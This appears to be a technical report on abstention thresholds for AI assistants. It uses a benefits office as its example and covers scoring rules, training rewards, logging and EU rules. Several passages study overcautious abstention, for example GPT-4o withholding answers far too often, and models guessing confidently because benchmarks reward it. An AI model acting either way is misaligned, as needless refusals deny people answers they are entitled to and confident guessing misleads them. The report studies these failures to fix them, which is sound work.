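If the benefits office told GPT-4o to answer only when it was more than 80 percent confident, the model would be as likely to abstain as to answer even at 99 percent confidence. To bring that even split down to 80 percent confidence, the office would have to set the threshold in its instruction to 46 percent. The threshold would have to be about 54 percent for Gemma and 76 percent for DeepSeek, which followed the instruction most closely.

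Part of the gap may arise because c is a calibrated token probability, while the model was supposed to use its own estimate. Whatever the reason, the office would get too many abstentions and gain little accuracy from them, because each 10-point rise in the stated threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy on answered questions by only about 1 percentage point.

The figures for Gemma come from a different prompt, because the original had little effect on it. With the original, Gemma abstained on less than 5 percent of questions until the stated threshold reached 80 percent, and on only about 34 percent above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80 percent of questions at a stated threshold of 100 percent. The researchers used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at that threshold.

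An office that puts a threshold in its prompt should therefore treat the number as an adjustable setting rather than a literal probability. Staff can run the assistant on questions with known answers at several settings, measure coverage and selective risk at each, and then choose one. They need to repeat the test whenever they change the model or reword the instruction, even if the new wording means the same thing.

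### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to two stages of development. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthday of a person whom the text mentions once. The researchers prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting true statements from false ones, provided that far more false statements than true ones are possible. So if 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

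Developers could correct this in the second stage, post-training, by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore raises the expected score. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions, an honest "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contained false claims.

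Their proposed remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions of each test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

Both sides contain −pt, so this simplifies to p > t, which makes the target t the break-even accuracy. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.50, 3 for 0.75, 4 for 0.80 and 9 for 0.90. The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but a penalty of 2 would correspond to a target of 0.67.

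The rule is equivalent to Chow's. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points. The first loss is 1 − t times the second, so the break-even accuracy is t. The benefits office's costs are 2 for an abstention and 10 for an error, which give t = 0.8, so it would test a model by subtracting 4 points for each error.

Earlier tests had penalized errors, but here the model is also told the target, so the same model can score best at every target if it adjusts its answers. Without a stated target, the best-scoring model would depend on the size of the penalty, with heavier penalties favoring more cautious models. Testing at several targets would also show whether a model adjusts as it should. By this standard, GPT-4o was far too cautious in the experiment with stated thresholds.

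Kalai and colleagues support their argument with proofs and a survey of tests, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether the models would guess less.

### What the scoring rule does to a ranking

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, where models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a separate model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and about 3 percent of the questions are faulty. The last three columns below are calculated from the published percentages using the definition of selective risk and the scoring rule. Scores are per 100 questions.

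| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk | Score at t = 0.50 | Score at t = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | −51 | −276 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | −4 | −82 |

The model o4-mini is 2 percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher under the scoring rule at any target above about 4 percent. A system that always abstained would score 0, which is better than both models at either target in the table. Only 46 percent of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers were right, so it still answered far too often for a user with a break-even accuracy of 80 percent.

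The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5* presents gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. The newer model seems to have avoided many errors while losing few right answers, but the comparison cannot establish this tradeoff because the two models may differ in what they know as well as in how readily they abstain. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these error rates should not be taken as current.

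OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. According to the company's post, the Model Spec states that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. This guideline does not specify how uncertain a model should be before it abstains.

Models often give no sign of uncertainty when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested several language models, which hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. A team that treated every hedged reply as an abstention would catch only a quarter of the errors and withhold a ninth of the right answers. When a question omitted something the models needed to know, such as which person it was about, only 27 of 471 attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated what the model had assumed.

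### Telling the model what errors cost

A team can also put a scoring rule into the prompt of a finished model. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt with three parts. It asks the model to state its confidence. It announces 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". And it lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile when

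p − (1 − p) > 0.4

so the break-even accuracy is 70 percent.

After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess so they could count needless abstentions directly. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. They compared their prompt with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with an external gate on the model's stated confidence, with a threshold that gave the same coverage as I-CALM.

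| Model | Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of right answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | plain instruction | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | external gate | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | plain instruction | 70.4% | 32.5% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | external gate | 70.6% | 33.0% | 85.2% |
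| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | plain instruction | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | external gate | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

The plain instruction caused the most needless abstention. It led GPT-5 mini to withhold more than half of its correct answers and Llama to stop answering almost entirely. The same instruction worked reasonably well on Gemini, so a team cannot assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

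I-CALM avoided this excess, but it did not clearly beat the gate. Zong and colleagues scored each method by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of right answers released and subtracting 1. They report an average improvement of 28.7 percent over the gate, but most of it comes from Llama, the least accurate model. I-CALM scored 78 percent higher than the gate on Llama, 16 percent higher on Gemini and 8 percent lower on GPT-5 mini.

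Based on the table's figures, about 20 percent of the answers GPT-5 mini withheld under I-CALM would have been right. That is far below the break-even accuracy of 70 percent, so withholding them was worthwhile overall. The answers it gave were right 64.5 percent of the time, which is also below 70 percent, so the model still answered too often under the payoffs in its prompt.

Removing the payoffs from GPT-5 mini's prompt raised coverage from 56 to 76 percent and selective risk from 36 to 43 percent. Removing the request to state a confidence instead lowered coverage to 25 percent and selective risk to 26 percent, but it also made the model worse at choosing which answers to withhold.

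The payoffs worked, but the model did not use them to calculate when to abstain. In a further test on GPT-5 mini, apparently without the five principles, the researchers raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100. This raises the accuracy at which answering and abstaining score equally from 70 to 99.4 percent, so the model should have abstained on almost every question it was not sure of. Selective risk hardly changed, going from 41.8 to 42.5 percent. When the researchers instead offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, GPT-5 mini still released 68 percent of its right answers, although a model that maximized its score would never have answered. A team that writes its actual payoffs into a prompt therefore cannot expect the model to abstain at the matching threshold.

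### Training that discourages or rewards abstention

The alternative is to build the incentive to abstain into training. Many developers now train models to reason step by step with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely. When a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward creates the same incentive to guess as a test scored only on accuracy.

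In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found signs of this effect when they tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had false premises, and others lacked a necessary detail or asked about events after the model's training. They also made new unanswerable problems by deleting the background from mathematics and science questions, so that a problem might ask for a total without giving any of the amounts. A model should abstain on such questions even if its confidence is high.

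The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly zero on one medical dataset to nearly 100 percent on a set of questions with unknown answers. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than similar models without it. Their reasoning sometimes included expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason longer improved their accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally made them abstain even less.

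Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded only right answers reduced recall. This result supports the argument about guessing, but it comes from one small family of models, and every model in the study dates from 2025 or earlier.

A carefully written system prompt raised recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained. Recall does not count needless abstentions, so a model that always abstained would score 100 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions, and found it generally high. This suggests that the models seldom declined answerable questions in these tests, but the evidence is indirect because precision also depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. The researchers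 also counted caveats and partial answers as abstentions, and the language model that sorted the replies was right on 88 percent of a hand-checked sample.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, describe two rewards that take confidence into account. Both require the model to state a confidence s between 0 and 1 with each answer. The first is an earlier method called RLCR. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

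y − (s − y)²

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, and 0.04 if it stated 0.2. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right, so this method trains the model to be calibrated.

Luo and colleagues argue that a gate needs good ranking more than calibration, and they propose a reward based on rank, called RLSR. It targets the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Suppose the model produces four answers. If the most confident one is wrong, it adds 1 to the selective risk when the system gives one answer, 1/2 when it gives two, 1/3 when it gives three and 1/4 when it gives all four. These add up to 2.08. An error in the least confident answer counts only at full coverage, where it adds 1/4. RLSR uses these sums as weights:

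| Rank by confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | +2.08 | −2.08 |
| Second | +1.08 | −1.08 |
| Third | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Lowest | +0.25 | −0.25 |

During training, RLSR ranks a pooled batch of answers to several questions. Luo and colleagues report that it gives a substantially better trade-off between selective risk and coverage than the plain reward or RLCR, both on tasks like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. RLSR trains the score, and an external gate determines whether the model abstains, so whether needless abstentions increase depends on the threshold the team chooses for the trained model.

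The reward may also blur the difference between answers above and below the threshold. An answer with weight w and probability p of being right has an expected reward of w(2p − 1). If the other answers in the batch are held fixed, moving an answer up the ranking raises its expected reward whenever p is above 0.5. The reward therefore favors high stated confidence both for an answer that is 60 percent likely to be right and for one that is 95 percent likely. At a break-even accuracy of 80 percent, the benefits office needs to withhold the first answer and release the second. Before adopting a model trained this way, the office should check on its own questions whether stated confidence still separates such answers.

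## What to record about each abstention

Someone reviewing the threshold at the benefits office will mainly need to check whether the answers withheld on some class of cases were right more often than the break-even accuracy. That requires knowing what the assistant would have told each claimant, whether it was right, and how much the hand-off cost. A log with only a date and the word "abstained" has none of this information. The office can decide what else to store by listing what each calculation needs.

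### Fields that the calculations need

The basic figure is the share of withheld answers that were right. To compute it, the reviewer needs the question, the withheld answer and a correct answer to compare it with. Saving each withheld answer takes more storage than running the question through the assistant again later, but the second run might produce a different answer. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's preferred option sometimes changed when only the prompt changed.

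The record can store the input as a reference to the question in the office's case system, as long as nobody edits or deletes the original. It also needs a topic, because reviewers judge over-abstention topic by topic, and a time, because correct answers change. For example, if an appeal deadline changes from two weeks to one month on 1 April, the answer "one month" is wrong before that date.

If the record omits the versions of the model, prompt, retrieval index and calibration, a reviewer may combine results from two different systems. Suppose the assistant withheld 100 answers about payment dates before a model update, 60 of them right, and 100 after it, 90 of them right. The updated assistant is abstaining too often, because 90 percent of its withheld answers were right and the break-even accuracy is 80 percent. A reviewer who saw only the combined figure of 75 percent would miss this,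 because that figure is below break-even and suggests that the abstentions were justified.

If the gate uses a calibrated score, the record should include both that score and the raw one. The gate compared the calibrated score with the threshold, and the raw score lets the office repair a faulty calibration later. Both should be stored with enough decimal places, because if the threshold is 0.80, a score of 0.796 stored as 0.80 makes the abstention look like a software fault. Broad categories such as "medium" are worse, because nobody can test a threshold that falls inside one. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, describes a system at the software company Atlassian that stores raw scores so that its operators can move a threshold without redeploying the system.

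Each record should include the threshold that applied, because thresholds may differ between topics and change over time. Without it, a reviewer cannot identify the cases where a small change to the threshold would have changed the outcome.

Systems that combine evidence from several documents should also record every document they read, including those that did not support the answer. Wu gives the example of a model that reads each source separately and judges whether it supports a conclusion. The model finds support in 90 percent of sources when the conclusion is true and in 20 percent when it is false. Each supporting source therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each non-supporting source multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. If the conclusion starts with a probability of 20 percent and two of three sources support it, the probability rises to 39 percent. If two of six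 sources support it, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. A score that counts only supporting sources is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only that score would treat them as equally uncertain. The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, and it does not apply to documents that the search never returned.

The reason code lets the reviewer count different kinds of abstention separately. If the office uses random release, each record also needs the probability of release at the time, because the reviewer cannot simply average released answers from groups with different probabilities.

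The remaining fields concern the fallback. The break-even accuracy of 0.80 is based on a hand-off cost of 2, which the office can confirm only by recording what happened after each hand-off. If one claimant in ten never received a reply, the earlier calculation for abandoned questions gives a cost of 2.8 and a break-even accuracy of 0.72. The office should record delay in hours and staff time in minutes, rather than the figure 2, so that it can recalculate the cost if it changes its mind about how much waiting matters.

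Finally, the record should allow corrections, because a caseworker's reply may turn out to be wrong. If 150 of 200 withheld answers match the caseworkers' replies, their apparent accuracy is 75 percent. If the office later corrects 14 of the other 50 replies, and the corrected replies match the withheld answers, the apparent accuracy rises from below the break-even accuracy to above it, at 82 percent. Staff should add each correction as a new, dated entry and leave the original reply in place.

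### A complete record

In this example, a claimant's payment falls due on a public holiday. The assistant finds a leaflet that says the office pays on the next working day and a newer circular that says it pays on the previous working day.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Case number | 2026-031877 |
| Time | 24 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Input | Link to the question: "My payment is due on Easter Monday. When will I get it?" |
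| Topic | Payment dates |
| Documents read | Leaflet 12, circular 40, and two that did not mention holidays |
| Versions | Model 4.2; prompt 17; index of 20 March; calibration 9 |
| Raw score | 0.914 |
| Calibrated score | 0.771 |
| Threshold in force | 0.80 |
| Status and reason | Abstained; conflicting sources |
| Withheld answer | "Thursday 2 April" |
| Random release | Probability 0.02; not released |
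| Fallback | Payments caseworker, who did not see the withheld answer |
| Result | 26 March, 10:15: caseworker replied "Tuesday 7 April" |
| Delay and cost | Just under 48 hours; 9 minutes of staff time |
| Later correction | 2 April: payment arrived, so the caseworker's reply was wrong |

The withheld answer was right, and a threshold of 0.75 would have released it. Before the correction, a reviewer comparing it with the caseworker's reply would have marked it wrong. One such case is weak evidence about the threshold, but a few hundred would be good evidence that the assistant abstains too often on payment dates.

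When the assistant abstains, software can fill in every field down to the choice of fallback. The caseworker adds only a reply, and the case system can time the work. Keeping manual entry this short matters because busy staff will probably skip a long form, especially on difficult cases.

### Why answered cases need the same fields

Records of abstentions alone cannot show whether a system abstains too rarely. In the office's check of 1,000 past questions, 39 of the 50 answers scoring from 0.75 up to 0.80 were right (78 percent), as were 102 of the 120 scoring from 0.80 up to 0.90 (85 percent). Accuracy therefore probably passes 80 percent near the current threshold. A reviewer with only the first figure would know that the office should not lower the threshold, but could not tell whether to raise it.

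For an answered case, the fallback fields can record what the claimant did next, such as complaining, asking again or phoning the office. A claimant who gets an answer and phones anyway takes up as much staff time as one the assistant handed off. If the log leaves out these calls, answered cases will seem to take less staff time than they do.

### How one evaluation lost its abstentions

Even a detailed log is of little use if someone removes the relevant cases before the review. Wu reports an example of this from the Atlassian system, which identifies why business deals ended as they did. A language model reads each transcript of conversations about a deal separately and either picks a reason or reports insufficient evidence. The system weights each finding 0, 0.3 or 1, adds up the weights for each reason, and names a reason only if its total reaches 1. If none does, the system abstains.

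The team had 1,000 labeled deals, of which 991 had transcripts. For some, the correct label was "not determinable", meaning the system should abstain. The filter that chose deals for the evaluation removed all of these and many others, leaving 162. The team used 129 for calibration and tested the system on the other 33. Wu does not report how many of the removed deals were "not determinable".

Suppose the benefits office tests its assistant on 100 questions, 40 of which nobody could answer from the information supplied. The assistant abstains on 35 of those 40 and on 15 of the 60 answerable questions. It answers the remaining 50 and gets 8 wrong, including the 5 unanswerable ones.

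| Measure | All 100 questions | After removing the 40 unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 75% |
| Selective risk | 16% | 7% |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 35 of 50 | 0 of 15 |

The filter more than halves the measured error rate because it excludes the assistant's attempts to answer unanswerable questions. It also excludes every abstention that was clearly necessary, so the 15 that remain look unnecessary.

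Wu acknowledges the problem and makes no numerical claim about the benefit of abstaining. On the 33 deals, 82 percent of the reasons named were correct (the precision) when each transcript was read separately with a summary of earlier ones, compared with 65 percent when all the transcripts were put into one prompt. But reading them separately found only 46 percent of the correct reasons, compared with 61 percent for the single prompt. The test was so small that these differences could be due to chance. Even a larger test could not show whether the more cautious method abstained on the right deals, because the data were filtered.

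Wu proposes to restore the missing deals, treat "not determinable" as a correct answer, and compare the system with one that abstains equally often but at random. If the system does no better, its score doesn't help decide when to abstain. The team kept the model's finding for each transcript, so it can also test other ways of combining them without rerunning the model.

The benefits office could easily make the same mistake by dropping questions its caseworkers couldn't resolve. These questions need their own label, such as "no correct answer found", and must stay in the totals. Pending cases need a separate label. In another part of Wu's study, a model predicted whether deals would succeed, and the precision figures for its thresholds left out roughly 9,100 deals that had not yet ended. Wu warns against reading those figures as the precision of the system in use, because nobody knows when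 a prediction is made which deals will end within the period.

### Finding abstentions that never reach the log

Some claimants get no answer even though the log contains no abstention. The simplest check is to give each question a case number as soon as the claimant submits it, then compare the totals at each stage. If the website received 10,300 questions in a month and the assistant logged 10,000, the office needs to find out what happened to the other 300. It might find that a spam filter blocked 180 of them and that the connection timed out on the rest. Staff should read a sample of the blocked questions, because a filter that blocks messages with unusual spelling may mostly block claimants who write in a second language.

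Timeouts are easier to find if the software creates a record when a question arrives and completes it when the reply appears on the claimant's screen. A record that is still incomplete after a few minutes indicates a failure. A program that writes a record only after producing a reply will miss these cases. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging from May 2026, supports this design because its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen.

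Vague replies are harder to detect because the log marks them as answered. "Payment dates can vary, so please check with the office" gives the claimant nothing she can act on. Staff can read a random sample of answered cases and mark those that don't answer the question. If 3 percent of the 7,500 monthly answers are vague in this way, 225 are really abstentions, and coverage is 72.75 percent instead of 75. A language model can screen many more replies than staff can. But a model with 88 percent accuracy, like the sorter in *AbstentionBench*, is too inaccurate to measure a problem that affects 3 percent of cases.

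Some claimants give up, either by closing the page before the reply loads or by ignoring a clarifying question. Others reword the same question until the assistant answers. If it answers on the third try, the log shows two abstentions for someone who did get an answer, so it overstates how many people went without help. It may also hide a worse problem, which is that the assistant answered the third wording only because it left out a complicating fact. Linking all the questions in a conversation reveals both giving up and rewording. The office can also look for people who phoned within a week of using the assistant, although this will miss anyone who gave up entirely. A short survey of claimants who left partway would reach some of them.

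### The risks of storing withheld answers

A withheld answer may contain an unreliable guess about a claimant's income, health or relationship, which is personal data under EU law even if it is wrong. The office can reduce the privacy risk by storing withheld answers separately from claimants' names, letting only reviewers read them, and deleting the text once staff have marked it right or wrong. It can keep the mark, the scores and the topic longer because they reveal much less.

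Deleting the text too early would bias the review. If the office erased it after 30 days but some corrections took four months, the cases with late corrections would disappear or keep the wrong mark, and these are likely to be the hard ones. CEN's draft similarly requires providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause. At the benefits office, a sensible retention period would cover the time allowed for an appeal plus the usual time to decide one.

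The office could also store withheld answers for only a random fifth of abstentions. That would still leave 500 a month, and if about 80 percent of them were right, the estimate of that share would typically be off by √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. This is accurate enough for an overall figure, but an estimate for a topic with only 20 stored cases would be too rough.

The caseworker whose reply will serve as the standard may also be influenced by seeing the withheld answer. Suppose 76 percent of withheld answers are right, and caseworkers make no mistakes of their own but accept a wrong suggestion one time in five. Of every 100 withheld answers, about 5 of the 24 wrong ones will then match the caseworker's reply. The measured accuracy rises to 81 percent, and the office wrongly concludes that the assistant abstains too often. This is another reason to hide the withheld answer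 until the caseworker has saved a draft. The case system should also record whether anyone opened the answer earlier. Information can also leak from staff to the model, so Wu's team kept the reason entered by human staff out of the prompt to prevent the model from copying the label used to score it.

The most serious risk is that someone later treats a withheld answer as a decision. If a program copied "not entitled" from the audit log into a claimant's file, a caseworker might reject that person's next claim because of an answer the assistant was too unsure to give. Atlassian's system partly guards against this by marking every value it writes as machine-generated, linking it to the supporting sources, and writing only into empty fields so that it never replaces a human entry.

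The last rule would be dangerous for withheld answers, because an abstention leaves the answer field empty on purpose. The benefits office should store withheld answers in a separate database that no claims-handling program can read, and label each one with something such as "withheld, not a decision". Labels alone are weak protection, because there is no evidence that staff pay attention to them. Wu notes that nobody has studied how the system's outputs affect people's decisions.

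Despite these risks, the benefits office has good reason to store withheld answers for a limited time, because without them it cannot directly check whether the system abstained too often.

### What the law and draft standards require

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components of regulated products and AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III. One of those purposes is assessing, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules may fall outside the list, but one that tells a claimant whether she will keep her housing payment is much closer to the listed use, so the office would need legal advice.

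Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the online copy of *Article 12* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the organization using the system. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on organizations that use the system, such as the benefits office.

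None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, according to the trade association Leaseurope, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. That law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

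The three articles do not mention abstentions, confidence scores, thresholds or withheld answers. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, and those logs must include the input data only for searches that led to a match. An office could therefore meet all three articles and still be unable to tell whether its assistant abstains too often.

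*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues for a broader reading of the law. It holds that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures arise in delegation and oversight. On that reading, the benefits office would have to log what happened after each hand-off. The wording of Article 12 does not settle whether the paper's interpretation is correct.

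Two standards in preparation give more detail. The draft of the international one, ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). It lists triggers for logging that include software errors, inputs outside the system's intended domain, the outcomes of user requests and human interventions. Abstention is not listed separately, though an office could log it as the outcome of a request. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German technology association's summary of the second standard, adds that logs must cover failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalation. Those fields would capture much of a hand-off if the provider classed abstentions as failures. The summary does not list scores, thresholds or withheld answers as required contents, and says that the draft imposes no fixed format.

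The European draft from CEN is meant to help providers comply with Article 12. It defines traceability as the ability to check from the logs that a system is working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. An assistant that has abstained far too often ever since it was placed on the market could pass that check.

Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the European standard was out for comment. DIN's project page for the German edition, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), already uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but gives no publication date, so the office should check ISO's catalogue before citing the standard as published.

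The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 would also require a system's technical documentation to explain and justify which events the system logs. An office that buys an assistant can ask its supplier for this explanation now, and use the contract to require any missing log fields.

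## Finding out whether the withheld answers were right

The log records what the benefits assistant would have told each claimant. To check a withheld answer, the office also needs the correct answer, and how it can get it depends on the question.

When the assistant withholds an answer, the correct one often becomes known anyway. If it hands off a question about a payment date, a caseworker looks up the date and replies. In other cases, the office can pay an expert to find the answer. If a claimant never replied to the assistant's clarifying question, nobody worked out what she was entitled to, but an expert could still do so from her file. Some outcomes exist only if somebody acts. Suppose the office also makes small hardship loans and uses a classifier to predict whether each applicant will repay. If the office refuses everyone on whom the classifier abstains, there will be no repayment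 records for those applicants.

### Comparing withheld answers with caseworkers' replies

The office can compare each withheld answer with the caseworker's reply when staff resolve the question anyway. This takes little extra work and covers most abstentions, but it leaves out questions that never got a reply. Suppose 2,200 of the month's 2,500 abstentions have a reply, and the withheld answer matches it in 1,760 of them, or 80 percent. The overall share of right answers would then be between 70 percent, if the other 300 withheld answers were all wrong, and 82 percent, if they were all right.

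The comparison measures agreement, which differs from accuracy because caseworkers make mistakes. Let a be the share of withheld answers that are right and h the caseworkers' error rate. If the assistant and the caseworkers make mistakes independently and never give the same wrong answer, the share that match is

a × (1 − h)

If 84 percent of withheld answers are right and caseworkers get 10 percent of these questions wrong, only 76 percent will match the caseworkers' answers. The office would compare 76 percent with its break-even accuracy of 80 percent and conclude that the abstentions were justified. But 76 percent understates how often the withheld answers were right, and the caseworkers' errors lower the break-even accuracy to 70 percent.

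Shared mistakes distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose 70 of 100 withheld answers are right and the caseworkers' replies match all 70. In 12 of the other 30 cases, the assistant and the caseworker gave the same wrong answer because they relied on the same outdated leaflet. Then 82 answers match, and the assistant seems to abstain too often. Comparing answers cannot reveal shared mistakes, so someone has to check a sample of the matches as well as the mismatches.

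### Asking experts to judge a sample blind

An expert who checks answers against the current rules can catch both kinds of error, but each case takes time. The office might draw 200 withheld answers at random and mix them with 100 that the assistant released. For each case, the expert writes down the correct answer before marking the assistant's. The expert doesn't see the confidence scores or which answers the assistant withheld, because an expert who knew that the assistant had abstained might look harder for a fault. Mixing in released answers also lets the office compare accuracy above and below the threshold by the same standard.

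Checking 300 cases at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours. If about 80 percent of the 200 withheld answers are right, the estimate of that share will typically be off by 2.8 percentage points.

Experts make mistakes too, and the office can estimate how many by having two of them mark the same cases separately. If each marks a share e of the cases wrongly, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on a share

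2e(1 − e)

If two experts grade the same withheld answers and disagree on 10 percent of them, that would imply that each is wrong about 5 percent of the time. This estimate tends to be too low, because two experts who misread a rule in the same way will agree. A third expert can settle the disagreements.

### Outcomes that exist only if someone acts

Neither method works for the hardship loans, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. Risk-assessment tools predict whether a defendant released before trial will appear in court and whether he will commit another crime, but the court can observe these outcomes only for defendants who are released. *From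 Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, child welfare and hiring.

Collecting more data with the same outcomes missing does not show whether the withheld answers were right. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are recorded for a quarter of a population, half of them 0 and half 1. A classifier that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1 are each wrong on half the recorded cases. If every missing outcome is 0, the first classifier is wrong on 12.5 percent of the whole population and the second on 87.5 percent. If every missing outcome is 1, these figures swap. The records are the same in both cases, however many there are.

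Lenders respond with reject inference, assigning likely outcomes to rejected applicants so they can train or test a model on everyone who applied. The simplest version marks every rejected applicant as a bad risk. Another version, parceling, divides rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and marks a share of each band as bad. A related method, reweighting, assigns no outcomes but gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones.

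Researchers usually can't check whether such methods work. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66 percent went bad, meaning the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39 percent among the 39,579 applicants the company had accepted in the normal way.

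The researchers trained models with nine correction methods and tested them on the randomly approved loans. Only four of the nine had a better average rank than ignoring rejected applicants. Ignoring them gave an AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks applicants by risk, of 0.80. Marking them all as bad lowered it to 0.67, while the best method, which the researchers had designed, raised it to 0.82. That method leaves out the rejected applicants who differ most from accepted ones, and assigns outcomes only to those about whom a simple model is confident.

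The larger gain was in estimating a model's performance. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model only on accepted applicants, their estimate of its AUROC was typically off by 0.12. Their alternative also includes rejected applicants. It assigns each of them a random outcome, using the risk predicted by an earlier model as the probability, and computes AUROC on both groups together. Averaged over many draws, this estimate was off by only 0.01. The method depends on the earlier model being roughly right about rejected applicants, but in simulations it still did better than ignoring them when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predicted risks.

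Other evidence is less encouraging. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) returns to a correction that its author had helped apply to 9,780 credit applications at a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The paper concludes that the data do not identify what the method corrects for. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records include every fact that influenced the decisions. One reason is that these corrections give more weight to certain accepted applicants, which is impossible if the lender never accepts applicants of that kind.

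De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some missing outcomes where experts consistently agree about a case. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier methods that do this by recording a negative outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. But experts can share a prejudice. If every caseworker refuses loan applicants who have no fixed address, the method would record all those applicants as unable to repay.

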